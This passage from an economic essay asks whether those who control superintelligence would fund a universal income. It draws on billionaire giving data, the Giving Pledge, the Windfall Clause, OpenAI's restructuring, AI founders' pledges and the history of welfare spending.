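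The concentration of ownership in the epilogue might not happen. *AI 2040* assumes that many people would sell their claims, but if everyone received about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, all the money on Earth might not be enough to buy most of those claims. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the whole scenario, arguing that today's property rights are unlikely to survive superintelligence, in which case AI company shares would not get anyone a galaxy.

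If property did survive, governments could prevent permanent inequality without taking anything from today's owners. They could ban the sale of claims, as with the non-transferable shares that some economists propose. They could also leave most of the universe unclaimed for now. A supplement to the scenario considers distributing 10 percent of resources immediately, another 10 percent after a century and another 10 percent after a millennium. People born later could then receive something, and each round would be a chance to correct the mistakes of the one before. The risk is that whoever was most powerful when the next round came would take the resources meant for distribution.

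## How much the very rich give away now

Somebody would still have to choose to fund a permanent income for everyone, however cheap it became. Billionaires already have far more money than they could spend on themselves, so what they do with the rest gives some indication of how the people who control superintelligence might behave.

### Giving, output and wealth

Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA. This was 3 percent more than in 2024 after inflation, and about 2 percent of US output. If charities had handed it all out equally as cash, each American would have received about $1,800.

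Since the 1970s the share has stayed between about 1.6 and 2.3 percent, while the country's output per person has more than doubled. This mildly supports Alexander's argument in *Open Thread 415*, which doesn't depend on people becoming more generous.

Giving has not kept pace with wealth. American households' wealth has grown from about 3.5 times the country's yearly output in 1978 to nearly six times now, while yearly giving has fallen from roughly half a percent of that wealth to a third of a percent. Wealth has also become more concentrated. *Buffett, Huang and the Billionaire Era* (Rattner, 2026) reports that the richest 0.01 percent of Americans held 2.5 percent of all wealth in 1978 and 12.1 percent in 2025. If these 26,000 people gave away as large a share of their wealth as everyone else, total giving should have grown along with their fortunes, unless other people gave less.

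### How much billionaires differ

Forbes scores rich Americans by dividing what they have given away by the sum of what they have given away and what they still own. Someone who has given away $1 billion and has $9 billion left scores 10 percent. Forbes counts money that has reached charities, not money still in the donor's own foundation.

By this measure, the 400 richest Americans had given away $319 billion over their lifetimes, or 4.6 percent, down from 5 percent a year earlier, according to the 2025 edition that Graphic Online reprinted. Over that year, their total giving rose by $32 billion while their wealth grew by $1.2 trillion, so they gave less than three cents for every dollar they gained. Burleigh (2025), in *America’s billionaires are worth $5.7 trillion*, puts the giving of all American billionaires over a decade, including promises, at $185 billion, or about 3 percent of their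 wealth.

The averages hide enormous differences. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) lists the Forbes figures for the richest Americans, of whom these are the top ten:

| Person | Wealth, $ billion | Lifetime giving, $ billion | Forbes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 780 | 0.5 | 0.06% |
| Larry Page | 270 | 0.1 | 0.03% |
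| Jeff Bezos | 250 | 4.7 | 1.85% |
| Sergey Brin | 249 | 5.1 | 2.01% |
| Larry Ellison | 241 | 1.0 | 0.41% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 213 | 6.1 | 2.78% |
| Jensen Huang | 162 | 0.2 | 0.11% |
| Warren Buffett | 146 | 68.3 | 31.87% |
| Steve Ballmer | 141 | 6.5 | 4.41% |
| Michael Dell | 139 | 3.3 | 2.32% |

Buffett had 6 percent of the group's wealth and did 71 percent of its giving. The ten together gave 3.6 percent of their wealth, but the nine others gave only 1.1 percent of theirs. This resembles the earlier example in which one generous owner out of five funded nearly the whole payment. The investor George Soros has gone further, giving away 76 percent of his wealth, according to Fortune (2026).

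The most generous donors are rarely the richest people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* notes that 17 of the 25 biggest donors have given away more than a tenth of their wealth, but that Buffett is the only one of the 12 richest Americans to have done so. This is partly because giving money away moves people down the list, and because founders whose shares have just multiplied in value have had little time to give. But the people who controlled superintelligence would probably be like those founders, with fortunes that had grown very large very quickly.

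Generosity is also easier to sustain when a fortune grows fast. MacKenzie Scott received Amazon shares worth about $36 billion in a 2019 divorce and has since given away about $26 billion. She is still worth nearly $37 billion, according to Lake (2026), *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*. In 2025 she gave $7.2 billion, or about 16 percent of her fortune.

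In July 2026, Fortune reported that a Nobel laureate in economics had challenged Musk to donate a $1 trillion fortune by 2036, and that Musk replied, "I am actually going to do something along these lines". That one gift would be three times as large as everything the 400 richest Americans had given by 2025.

Today's gifts also cost donors less than they appear to. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar the very rich donate, because donations reduce the donors' income, estate and capital gains taxes. Those who control superintelligence would bear nearly the whole cost of their gifts if they paid little or no tax.

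### From pledge to recipient

In 2010 Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Only about 13 percent of American billionaires have signed, and they are presumably more willing to give than the rest.

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, used foundations' tax returns, press releases and Forbes estimates to try to find out how many signers had kept their pledge. They write for the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns against concentrated wealth. Fifty-seven American individuals, couples or families signed in the first year, and 32 of them were still billionaires in 2025. They had given away an average of 17.8 percent of their wealth, and only one couple, John and Laura Arnold, had reached half.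 The 32 signers' combined wealth had meanwhile risen by 283 percent, or 166 percent after inflation.

The study puts this growth at almost 19 percent a year by dividing the total by fifteen. With compounding, the rate is about 9 percent a year. Even at that lower rate, an owner who gave away 5 percent of their fortune each year would keep getting richer.

The results for the 32 make the pledge look worse than it is, because they leave out seven signers who had given away enough to stop being billionaires, and because the pledge lets signers wait until death to give. The Giving Pledge has also objected that the study uses incomplete data, according to Fortune (2025). The 22 signers who have died are a fairer test. Eight of them gave at least half of their wealth, and the average was 43 percent, although the courts had not finished settling some of the estates. One of the eight, Chuck Feeney,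 who made a fortune from duty-free shops, gave away all $8 billion of it while alive.

The first 57 signers had donated an estimated $206 billion, but $164 billion of that went to private foundations, usually their own. At least another $5 billion went to donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and hold the money until the donor suggests a charity. At most $37 billion went straight to working charities. The living billionaires among the signers would have had to give another $367 billion to reach half.

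American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. In 2024 the median payout at foundations with over $1 billion was 5.1 percent, according to *Gilded Giving 2026*, while foundations' investments had returned 7.2 percent a year over five years. If a foundation starts with $1 billion and pays out and earns at these rates, after about 17 years it will have paid out $1 billion and will still hold about $1.4 billion.

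Critics call this hoarding, and the complaint is fair for a charity that needs money now. But a permanent payment would need the same kind of endowment, one that pays out every year without shrinking. The weakness of these endowments is that the donor's family usually chooses who receives the money and can change its mind.

Buffett, who died on December 1, 2026, showed how a donor can keep a promise to give while changing who benefits. In 2006 he promised to give away all of his Berkshire Hathaway shares, mostly to the Gates Foundation. By 2024 the plan was for his three children to distribute what remained after his death, and in June 2026 Fortune reported that he had also broken from the "lifetime" pledge to the Gates Foundation. Hanson (2026), in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*, puts the remaining fortune at $157.5 billion. The shares must go to four family foundations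 by the end of 2034, but the foundations have no deadline for spending the money. Buffett may prove to be one of the most generous people in history, yet anyone who had relied on the original plan would have lost most of the income they expected.

Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, withdrew from the Giving Pledge in 2024, and Ellison amended his pledge to allow for giving to profit-making ventures, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signers to leave. Only four people signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), although the world has more than 3,400 billionaires. Buffett still called the pledge "quite a success" in March 2026, according to Shibu (2026) in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*.

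Death may be a bigger reason for giving now than it would be in the future. Bequests made up a tenth of American donations in 2025, and SSIR's *Slow Philanthropy* notes that about half of American billionaires are 70 or older. Many of them will soon have to decide who gets their money. If superintelligence led to medicine that stopped ageing, controllers could put off that decision indefinitely.

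### How much goes to people in need

Only a small part of this money resembles a basic income. In 2025 Americans gave $151.6 billion to religion, $92 billion to education and $27.3 billion to the arts. They gave $99.5 billion to human services, such as food banks and homeless shelters, and $33 billion to international affairs, including foreign aid charities. Human services and international affairs together received about 21 percent of all giving, or $387 per American, and part of that pays for staff and for services used mainly by people who are not poor.

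Churches and hospitals help poor people too, so these categories are only a rough guide. A 2007 study by Indiana University's Center on Philanthropy, *Patterns of Household Charitable Giving by Income Group, 2005*, found that about 8 percent of household donations paid for basic needs such as food and shelter. At most another 23 percent helped poor people in other ways, such as through scholarships or medical treatment.

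Gifts of cash to individuals are rarer still. Giving USA has a category for gifts to individuals, but most of it is medicine that drug companies' foundations give to patients. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor households, delivered a few hundred million dollars even in its busiest years up to 2024, which is less than a tenth of 1 percent of American giving.

The very rich give a larger share of their money to universities, hospitals and museums than other donors do. According to *The Giving Pledge at 15*, at least 24 of the first 57 signers gave most of their direct gifts to institutions they had founded, many of which carry their names. It would be harder to attach a donor's name to a monthly payment to 340 million people than to a medical school. Donors might change their priorities if most people lost their wages, because the need would be much more obvious, but current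 giving is little evidence of how many would.

### Experiments with richer and poorer people

Experiments can separate generosity from tax planning or the wish for a good reputation more easily than giving records can, at least for small sums. For *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy recruited more than 600 clients of a Dutch bank who each had over €1 million. Some played a "dictator game", in which one person receives €100 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has to accept the offer. The millionaires gave an average of 71 percent to strangers with low incomes and less to other millionaires. Across hundreds of earlier versions of the game, mostly with students, the average gift was about 28 percent.

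The millionaires knew they were taking part in a study. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017), in *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor, or Do They Just Have More Money?*, avoided this problem by delivering envelopes to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. The envelopes were thin enough to show their contents, which were either cash or a bank transfer card that only the intended recipient could use. Rich households passed on about twice as many envelopes as poor households.

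Poor households had more use for the cash, and they had more trouble finding time for errands when money was short. After allowing for these pressures, the three economists found no difference in how much rich and poor people cared about strangers. If they are right, getting richer makes people more helpful mainly because helping is less of a sacrifice for them, which is the effect Alexander's argument relies on.

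For someone with €1 million, €100 is 0.01 percent of their wealth. Paying every American $95,300 after millionfold growth would take an even smaller share of a sole controller's wealth, so in proportion the game may be closer to the controller's choice than it looks. People also stay fairly generous with larger sums. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries. On average they spent over $6,400 in ways that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. But *Stake Size Effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game Offers*, a review of many such games by Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), found that people in dictator games give a slightly smaller share when more money is involved.

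A bigger difference is that the experimenter supplies the money and asks people to decide how to share it. Nobody gives Larry Page money and asks him to make that decision, though he could give €71 to every poor person in the Netherlands tomorrow without noticing the cost. Generosity in these games also depends on what people are allowed to do. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, found that roughly seven in ten students gave something when they could only give or keep, but only about one in ten did when they could also take up to $5 from the other person. People who control superintelligence might be able to take almost anything from anyone, and no experiment has put people in that position or asked them to keep giving for a century.

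### What today's giving rates would pay for

A Forbes score is roughly the share of a person's lifetime gains that they have given away, leaving out what they spent or paid in tax. It can therefore stand in for the share of income that a controller might give each year. Suppose that controllers receive all of US output, and that they give at Musk's rate, at the average rate of the 400 richest Americans, or at Buffett's. After hundredfold growth, each American would get:

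| Giving rate | Yearly amount if all of it is cash | Yearly amount if 8% meets basic needs | Growth factor needed for $25,000 at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.06% | $5,700 | $460 | 5,500 |
| Middle, 4.6% | $438,000 | $35,000 | 71 |
| High, 32% | $3 million | $244,000 | 10 |

At the middle rate, controllers could support every American after 71-fold growth even if they spent only 8 percent of their donations on basic needs. At 18 percent growth a year, that would take about 26 years. Supporting everyone in the world in the same way would take 440-fold growth of the world economy. If controllers received only half of all output, these growth factors would double.

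If those who control superintelligence gave at the low rate, the economy would have to grow thousands of times larger for their giving to fund a permanent income for everyone. That would be a serious problem if a sole controller gave so little, but less serious if another large owner gave as generously as Buffett.

Donors' choice of causes matters almost as much as the amount they give. After tenfold growth, giving at the middle rate would provide $3,500 per American if 8 percent of the money went to basic needs, but nearly $44,000 if all of it were paid out as cash. Controllers no more generous than today's billionaires could therefore support everyone fairly early, if they cared more about paying people an income than about universities, museums and their own foundations.

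## Whether AI companies and their founders have kept promises to share wealth

Billionaires' past giving may be a poor guide to how much the people who end up controlling superintelligence will give, because several of the most likely candidates have promised to give away much more. So far they have mostly kept the small promises that were due soon. But OpenAI once promised a charity nearly everything it might earn from superintelligence, then replaced that promise before paying anything.

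### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Oxford, outlines a possible binding promise of this kind. An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. The suggested rates work like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything more.

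Suppose a company made $5 trillion in profit in a year when the world produced $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest. The total of $488 billion is about a tenth of its profit.

The brackets depend on each company's own share of the world economy, so the number of companies matters a great deal. If the world economy grew a hundredfold and a group of equally large companies earned all the income, the clause would raise:

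| Number of companies | Total owed, as a share of world output | Yearly amount per person in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.8% | $721,000 |
| 10 | 18.1% | $279,000 |
| 100 | 0.9% | $13,900 |
| 1,000 | 0% | $0 |

With a thousand companies, people could still lose their wages to machines, and the clause would pay them nothing.

Signing the clause early costs a company little because the payments are unlikely and far away. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of owing the $488 billion every year from 2060. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars. Their assumptions give about $1 billion, but a large company could afford either amount. For comparison, the biggest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million, also in 2010 dollars.

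American law would probably let directors sign a promise to give away company money. Directors must act in the company's interests, but courts allow donations that might benefit the company, and they judge a decision by what directors could expect at the time. A promise can cost little when a company makes it, even if the amount due later is enormous. Stock options can grow in the same way. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth very little, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax.

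In a longer report with the same title, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) add that a company would gain the goodwill of employees, customers and governments as soon as it signed. Signing might also protect it from a public that had lost its jobs and could demand heavy taxes or seize the company. But they warn that time is short, because if a company thought it had an even chance of reaching those profits in five years, signing would cost it about $1.7 trillion in expectation. A company's willingness to sign is therefore some evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall soon.

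### Getting out of the contract

A company that had signed would have strong reasons to look for a way out. The 2020 report addresses the obvious loopholes. The clause could count the profits of subsidiaries. A company that paid its shareholders before meeting a legally binding debt under the clause would break the law. Selling the technology to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't help either, because the sale price would count as profit.

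The last answer works less well if the sale happens early. Suppose a technology has a 1 percent chance of earning $10 trillion in a single year, in a world economy of today's size. An outside buyer would value it at about $100 billion. The company that signed the clause would value it at about $82 billion, because it would owe $1.8 trillion of those earnings. Both sides gain if the technology sells for $95 billion. That is less than 0.1 percent of world output, so the seller owes nothing under the clause if its other profits are small.

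Suing might not help much. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, points out that a court would have to put a price on the chance of a future windfall. A judge who thought superintelligence far-fetched could dismiss that chance as "remote speculation" and award almost nothing. Courts also won't normally undo a sale to a buyer who acted honestly, or order a company to keep a promise it received nothing for.

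Breaking the contract could then make business sense. If keeping it cost $1 trillion, and the recipients had a 30 percent chance of winning that sum in court, breaking it would cost $300 billion on average, plus legal fees. The analysis suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, or promising a special class of shares instead of money. Courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something that nobody can buy elsewhere. Shares might also resolve O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that investors could prefer companies that had not signed.

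The deeper difficulty is holding a company to its commitment. Any company that owed a large sum under the clause would by definition be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might bribe judges or outlast its opponents. The 2020 report proposes giving the recipients' side access to any AI that could help the company win in court. This is ingenious, but someone would have to enforce that access too.

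No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, although OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report. If one did, the contract would be between the company and whichever body distributed the money, and they could agree to change it without asking the people it was meant to help. The clause has a clear advantage over most taxes because the money could go to people in any country.

### OpenAI's profit cap

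OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a profit-making arm to raise money, but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. OpenAI never said exactly what the nonprofit would do with the money. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander guesses that the plan was to build superintelligence, earn nearly all the money in the world, repay investors with a small fraction of it and distribute the rest as a basic income. He thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be.

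In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to become a more conventional company with an attached nonprofit that would fund work in areas such as health care, education and science. It argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. One investor said there had been talk of a change "so we're not capped on our upside". Alexander feared that investors would keep the gains from superintelligence and that everyone else would get only charitable projects such as hospitals.

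The final arrangement was better for the nonprofit than Alexander had feared. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October it completed the restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

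Whether the nonprofit lost money by this depends on how much the company earns. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under the original cap. They would receive the first $1 trillion that the company paid out, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. Leaving aside the extra rights, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| Total paid to owners over time | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share with 26 percent |
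|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The new arrangement gives the Foundation more if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, and much less if it takes over a large part of the economy. The extra rights would not reverse this, because even if they doubled the Foundation's stake to 52 percent, the old cap would have given it more once total payouts passed $2.1 trillion. The actual sums invested differed from those assumed here, and OpenAI had expected to set lower caps for later investors, but this would only change the payout total above which the cap gave the Foundation more.

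In OpenAI's defence, a 99 percent share would have been worth nothing to its nonprofit if there were no profits to share. If investors had refused to pay for the computers OpenAI needed, another company with no cap might have built superintelligence first. This is hard to test. But as the theory behind the Windfall Clause predicts, investors accepted the cap when extreme profits seemed remote and pressed to remove it as the company's value rose.

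The Foundation's present stake is harder to take away. Charity law requires the Foundation to use its assets for charitable purposes, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue if it doesn't. New share issues can still dilute the stake. Nobody outside the Foundation has a right to the money, and its directors, some of whom also sit on the company's board, decide who receives it.

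### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year its shares and rights were worth about $167 billion, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which excerpts a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned in December.

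Nearly all of those grants came from one small programme, a $50 million fund for nonprofits that OpenAI announced in September 2025 and finished on schedule. The first $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations in the United States. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation then paid the remaining $9.5 million and promised another $50 million for 2026.

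The larger commitments are much vaguer. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and reducing the risks of AI, but The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* notes that it hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) links this pledge partly to the jobs that AI may destroy. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (科创板日报, 2026).

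At $1 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion. The 5 percent rule would require a private foundation of its size to pay out more than $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally one. *$1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a charity expecting superintelligence soon should plan to spend all its money quickly.

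That is right if the aim is to make the arrival of superintelligence safer, since money spent afterwards would come too late. For a permanent payment the opposite may be true, because the Foundation would need to own as much of the company as possible when most people lost their wages. At a 4 percent return, its $167 billion stake would pay each American about $20 a year. The stake would have to grow about 1,300-fold to provide $25,000, and the Foundation would miss that growth on any shares it sold now.

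A better reason for concern is that the Foundation has not promised anyone an income. Its stated mission is that AI should benefit all of humanity, and medical research could help people everywhere. But the Foundation could spend $25 billion entirely on laboratories and safety research without breaking a promise.

### The pledges of Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away their own money, not the company's. Alexander relied on Amodei's promise to give away a tenth. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. He also said that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to matching those gifts.

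The larger pledge would matter a great deal at very high profits. Suppose both the American and the world economy grew a hundredfold, and one AI company earned a tenth of American output and paid all of it to its owners. That would be $326 trillion a year. Suppose also that the company's founders owned 10 percent of it. If the recipients distributed all the money equally as cash, the different promises would provide:

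| Promise | Amount each year | Per American, if only Americans receive it | Per person, if everyone in the world does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit cap that investors have already reached | $326 trillion | $953,000 | $39,300 |
| Foundation with 26 percent of the shares | $85 trillion | $248,000 | $10,200 |
| Windfall Clause | $41 trillion | $119,000 | $4,900 |
| Founders who give away 80 percent | $26 trillion | $76,000 | $3,100 |
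| Founders who give away 10 percent | $3 trillion | $9,500 | $390 |

All but the last would give every American more than $25,000 a year. But if the money were shared among everyone in the world, only the original profit cap would provide more than today's world output per person, about $15,400. People outside the United States may therefore have lost the most when OpenAI removed that cap.

A personal pledge is also the easiest of these promises to break. Nobody can sue a founder for changing their mind, and donors such as Buffett and Armstrong have changed their plans. Describing a pledge in a stock market filing wouldn't make it binding, because securities law punishes misleading statements but doesn't force people to carry out their charitable intentions. Founders who wanted to bind themselves could transfer the shares to a charity now.

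Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but Alexander found it unclear how far that status binds the company. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the directors' duty to weigh the public benefit, and the duty gives nobody else a claim on profits.

The founders can give to people in any country, but they can also spend everything on research, so a founder who fully kept the 80 percent pledge might still not pay anyone an income.

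### Who the leaders think should pay

When the leaders of AI companies talk about supporting people who lose their jobs, they mostly expect governments to do it. According to Knight (2026) in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Amodei has written that long-term income support for much of the workforce may become necessary and could be funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, predicts a "universal high income" and has called for "checks issued by the Federal government".

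Altman now prefers shared ownership to cash payments alone. Besides the Public Wealth Fund, OpenAI's policy paper suggests higher taxes on corporate income and the capital gains of the rich, and taxes related to automated labour (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*).

There are reasonable arguments for leaving a universal income to governments. No private donor could fund one today, and a tax applies to every company, so no company falls behind its competitors by being generous. But a founder who proposes a tax pays nothing until a legislature passes it.

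National programmes would also leave out most of the world's people. Musk's cheques would come from the American government, and OpenAI's proposed fund is for American citizens. A person in Nigeria who lost their livelihood to American AI would still depend on gifts or on their own government's ability to tax foreign companies.

Altman gave $14 million of his own money to a three-year basic income trial, according to Santens in *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why*. The same sum would pay 560 people $25,000 for one year. Altman and his husband have also signed the Giving Pledge, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Husband Among New Giving Pledge Signers* quotes their plan to support "technology that helps create abundance for people". That might mean more investment in technology and very little cash for people.

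### The AI Pledge for Humanity

Scott Santens, who has campaigned for basic income since 2013, grew tired of hearing AI leaders predict it without paying for any of it. In 2026 he launched *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, whose signers promise to use part of any AI-related earnings to "invest meaningfully" in basic income trials, cash programmes and campaigning. People without money to spare can sign in support.

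The founding signatories include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Altman, Musk and Amodei were not among them. Only 14 of the roughly 100 signatories gave a percentage, ranging from 0.25 percent of income to 90 percent. Moskovitz, probably the richest person on the list, gave no figure. According to its website, also titled *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, the pledge now has more than 1,000 signers.

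The pledge is not a contract, and signers can stop giving or decide for themselves what counts as meaningful. It calls for payments to all people and has signers in many countries, but does not commit anyone to funding an income abroad. If 1,000 signers each gave $5,000 a year, they could pay 200 people $25,000 each.

Santens accepts that private money cannot fund a basic income on the scale needed, and says that wealthy supporters should back the taxes that could fund it. He hopes the pledge will work mainly through embarrassment. Whenever an AI leader recommends a basic income, he wants people to reply with a link to the pledge and ask whether that leader will sign it.

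## Whether governments keep paying people whose work they do not need

AI company leaders who leave a universal income to governments are relying on institutions that already support huge numbers of people who do not work. In 2023 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, spent 9.4 percent of its output, about a fifth of all government spending, on benefits for old people and survivors, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*. Governments keep paying these recipients even though most will never work again, which counts against Drago and Laine's view that states look after people largely because they need those people's work.

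### How social spending grew

In 1820 hardly any government did this. Lindert, in *Social spending and the welfare state*, follows public spending on pensions, health care, unemployment, families and housing over two centuries, leaving out schools. As a percentage of output, it came to:

| Country | 1910 | 1950 | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.4 | 10.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| France | 0.8 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 31.0 |
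| Sweden | 1.0 | 8.7 | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| United States | 0.6 | 5.8 | 12.8 | 19.4 |
| Japan | 0.2 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 21.3 |

The patchy evidence that survives from 1500 to 1820 suggests that private and religious charity was always less than 1 percent of national income, except briefly in the Netherlands. Lindert (2023) adds that donors tend to give heavily to their own social and economic group.

Alexander's argument would still work if the share of income that American governments redistribute fell by 96 percent. Over the twentieth century, social spending instead rose more than tenfold as a share of output in every country in the table, even though output was growing. Richer countries also tend to spend a larger share than poorer ones. This is probably the best historical evidence for optimism, but states' need for healthy and educated workers grew over the same period, so even a selfish government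 would have spent more.

Governments have also made large cuts. Britain spent 2.7 percent of its output on poor relief in 1820 but 1.1 percent in 1840. The Poor Law of 1834 was meant to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse if they wanted help. The Reform Act of 1832 had given the vote to more of the middle-class people who paid for relief, but not to the people who received it.

In the 1990s, the Dutch government cut social spending from 24 percent of output to 19 percent, partly by paying less to disabled people, even though all Dutch adults could vote. The Netherlands still spent a larger share of output in 2000 than any of the countries Lindert covers had spent in 1960. Total social spending has been much more durable than the payments to any particular group.

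### Why retired people do so well

Old people have gained the most. Lindert measures public spending per old person as a percentage of average output per person. This rose from zero in 1910 to 51 percent in 2010 in the United States, and from 3 percent to 80 percent in France. American spending on schools, per person of school age, rose only from 5 percent of average output to 27 percent. A government that cared only about future workers would have increased spending on children more than spending on the old.

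Voting is an obvious explanation for pensions, since old people can vote and children can't. In some economic models, old and middle-aged voters form a majority and make younger workers pay for pensions, even if those workers object. If voting power were the main reason for pensions, dictatorships should spend much less on them than democracies do.

*Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2003) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990, controlling for income, population, the share of old people, communist rule and the type of legal system. It found no statistically significant difference between democracies and dictatorships in spending on pensions or other social benefits. Dictatorships were more likely to torture people, and they collected more revenue (by about 4 percent of output) and spent more on the military (by over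 3 percent).

*Social Security and Democracy* (2002), an earlier paper by the same economists, looked at countries in southern Europe and South America and found that very different political histories could lead to the same pension policy. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only votes protect old people. They are less informative about full automation, because every dictatorship in the sample still needed people to work and fight for it.

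Averages can also hide who gets the money. Knutsen and Rasmussen (2017), in *The Autocratic Welfare State*, used data on 140 countries going back to the 1880s. They found that autocracies were as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, but that their pensions covered fewer groups of people. They argue that autocrats aim pensions at the groups whose support they need most, and that a pension programme makes a promise of future money more believable than a one-off gift would. Autocracies with pensions were less likely to collapse, which suggests the strategy works.

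An army officer who expects a good pension has a reason to keep the regime in power, which gives the ruler a reason to pay it. A ruler with robot soldiers would not need the officer's support and would lose that reason. The ruler might keep paying officers who had already retired, out of loyalty or to avoid trouble, but would gain little by offering pensions to anyone new.

Governments that introduce payments because they fear revolution can keep making them after the fear has passed. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) studied social policy after the Russian Revolution. To help judge which governments faced a believable threat at home, they used attendance at the 1919 meeting of the Communist International, Moscow's organisation for spreading revolution. Governments under greater threat expanded social policy more, and some of the differences lasted for decades. This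 is encouraging for anyone who wants to win a permanent payment while people still have leverage. But unions and left-wing parties also lasted for decades, so the policies may have survived because these groups kept defending them.

### People who expect to need the money themselves

Family ties and self-interest probably explain much of the support for pensions under both kinds of government, since nearly all workers have had parents and hope to grow old themselves. A 40-year-old who pays for strangers' pensions today expects to receive a pension funded by younger workers in 30 years. If the government cancelled pensions, that worker would have to save more and might demand higher pay. Retired people are therefore protected partly because people who are still working want pensions to continue.

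With full automation, there would be no workers, but voters would still have parents who needed the payment and would need it themselves, so they would have strong reasons to defend it. Unlike today's taxpayers, the people who control superintelligence would never expect to live on the payment, and neither would their relatives.

Disabled people who have never been able to work are a better test of whether governments pay people whose work they do not need. In the United States, many of them rely on Supplemental Security Income, which pays a single person up to $994 a month in 2026, while the average retired worker gets a little over $2,000 from Social Security. A single person loses Supplemental Security Income if they have more than $2,000 in savings and other countable assets, a limit Congress has not raised since 1989.

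American governments do support people who have nothing to bargain with, but at about half the rate they support pensioners and on much stricter terms. Even here the motives are mixed, since disabled people and their parents can vote. If the economy grew a hundredfold and support grew with it, half the rate for pensioners would still be far more than enough to prevent poverty. The asset limit is less reassuring, because it suggests that politicians may pay little attention to a group that cannot put much pressure on them.

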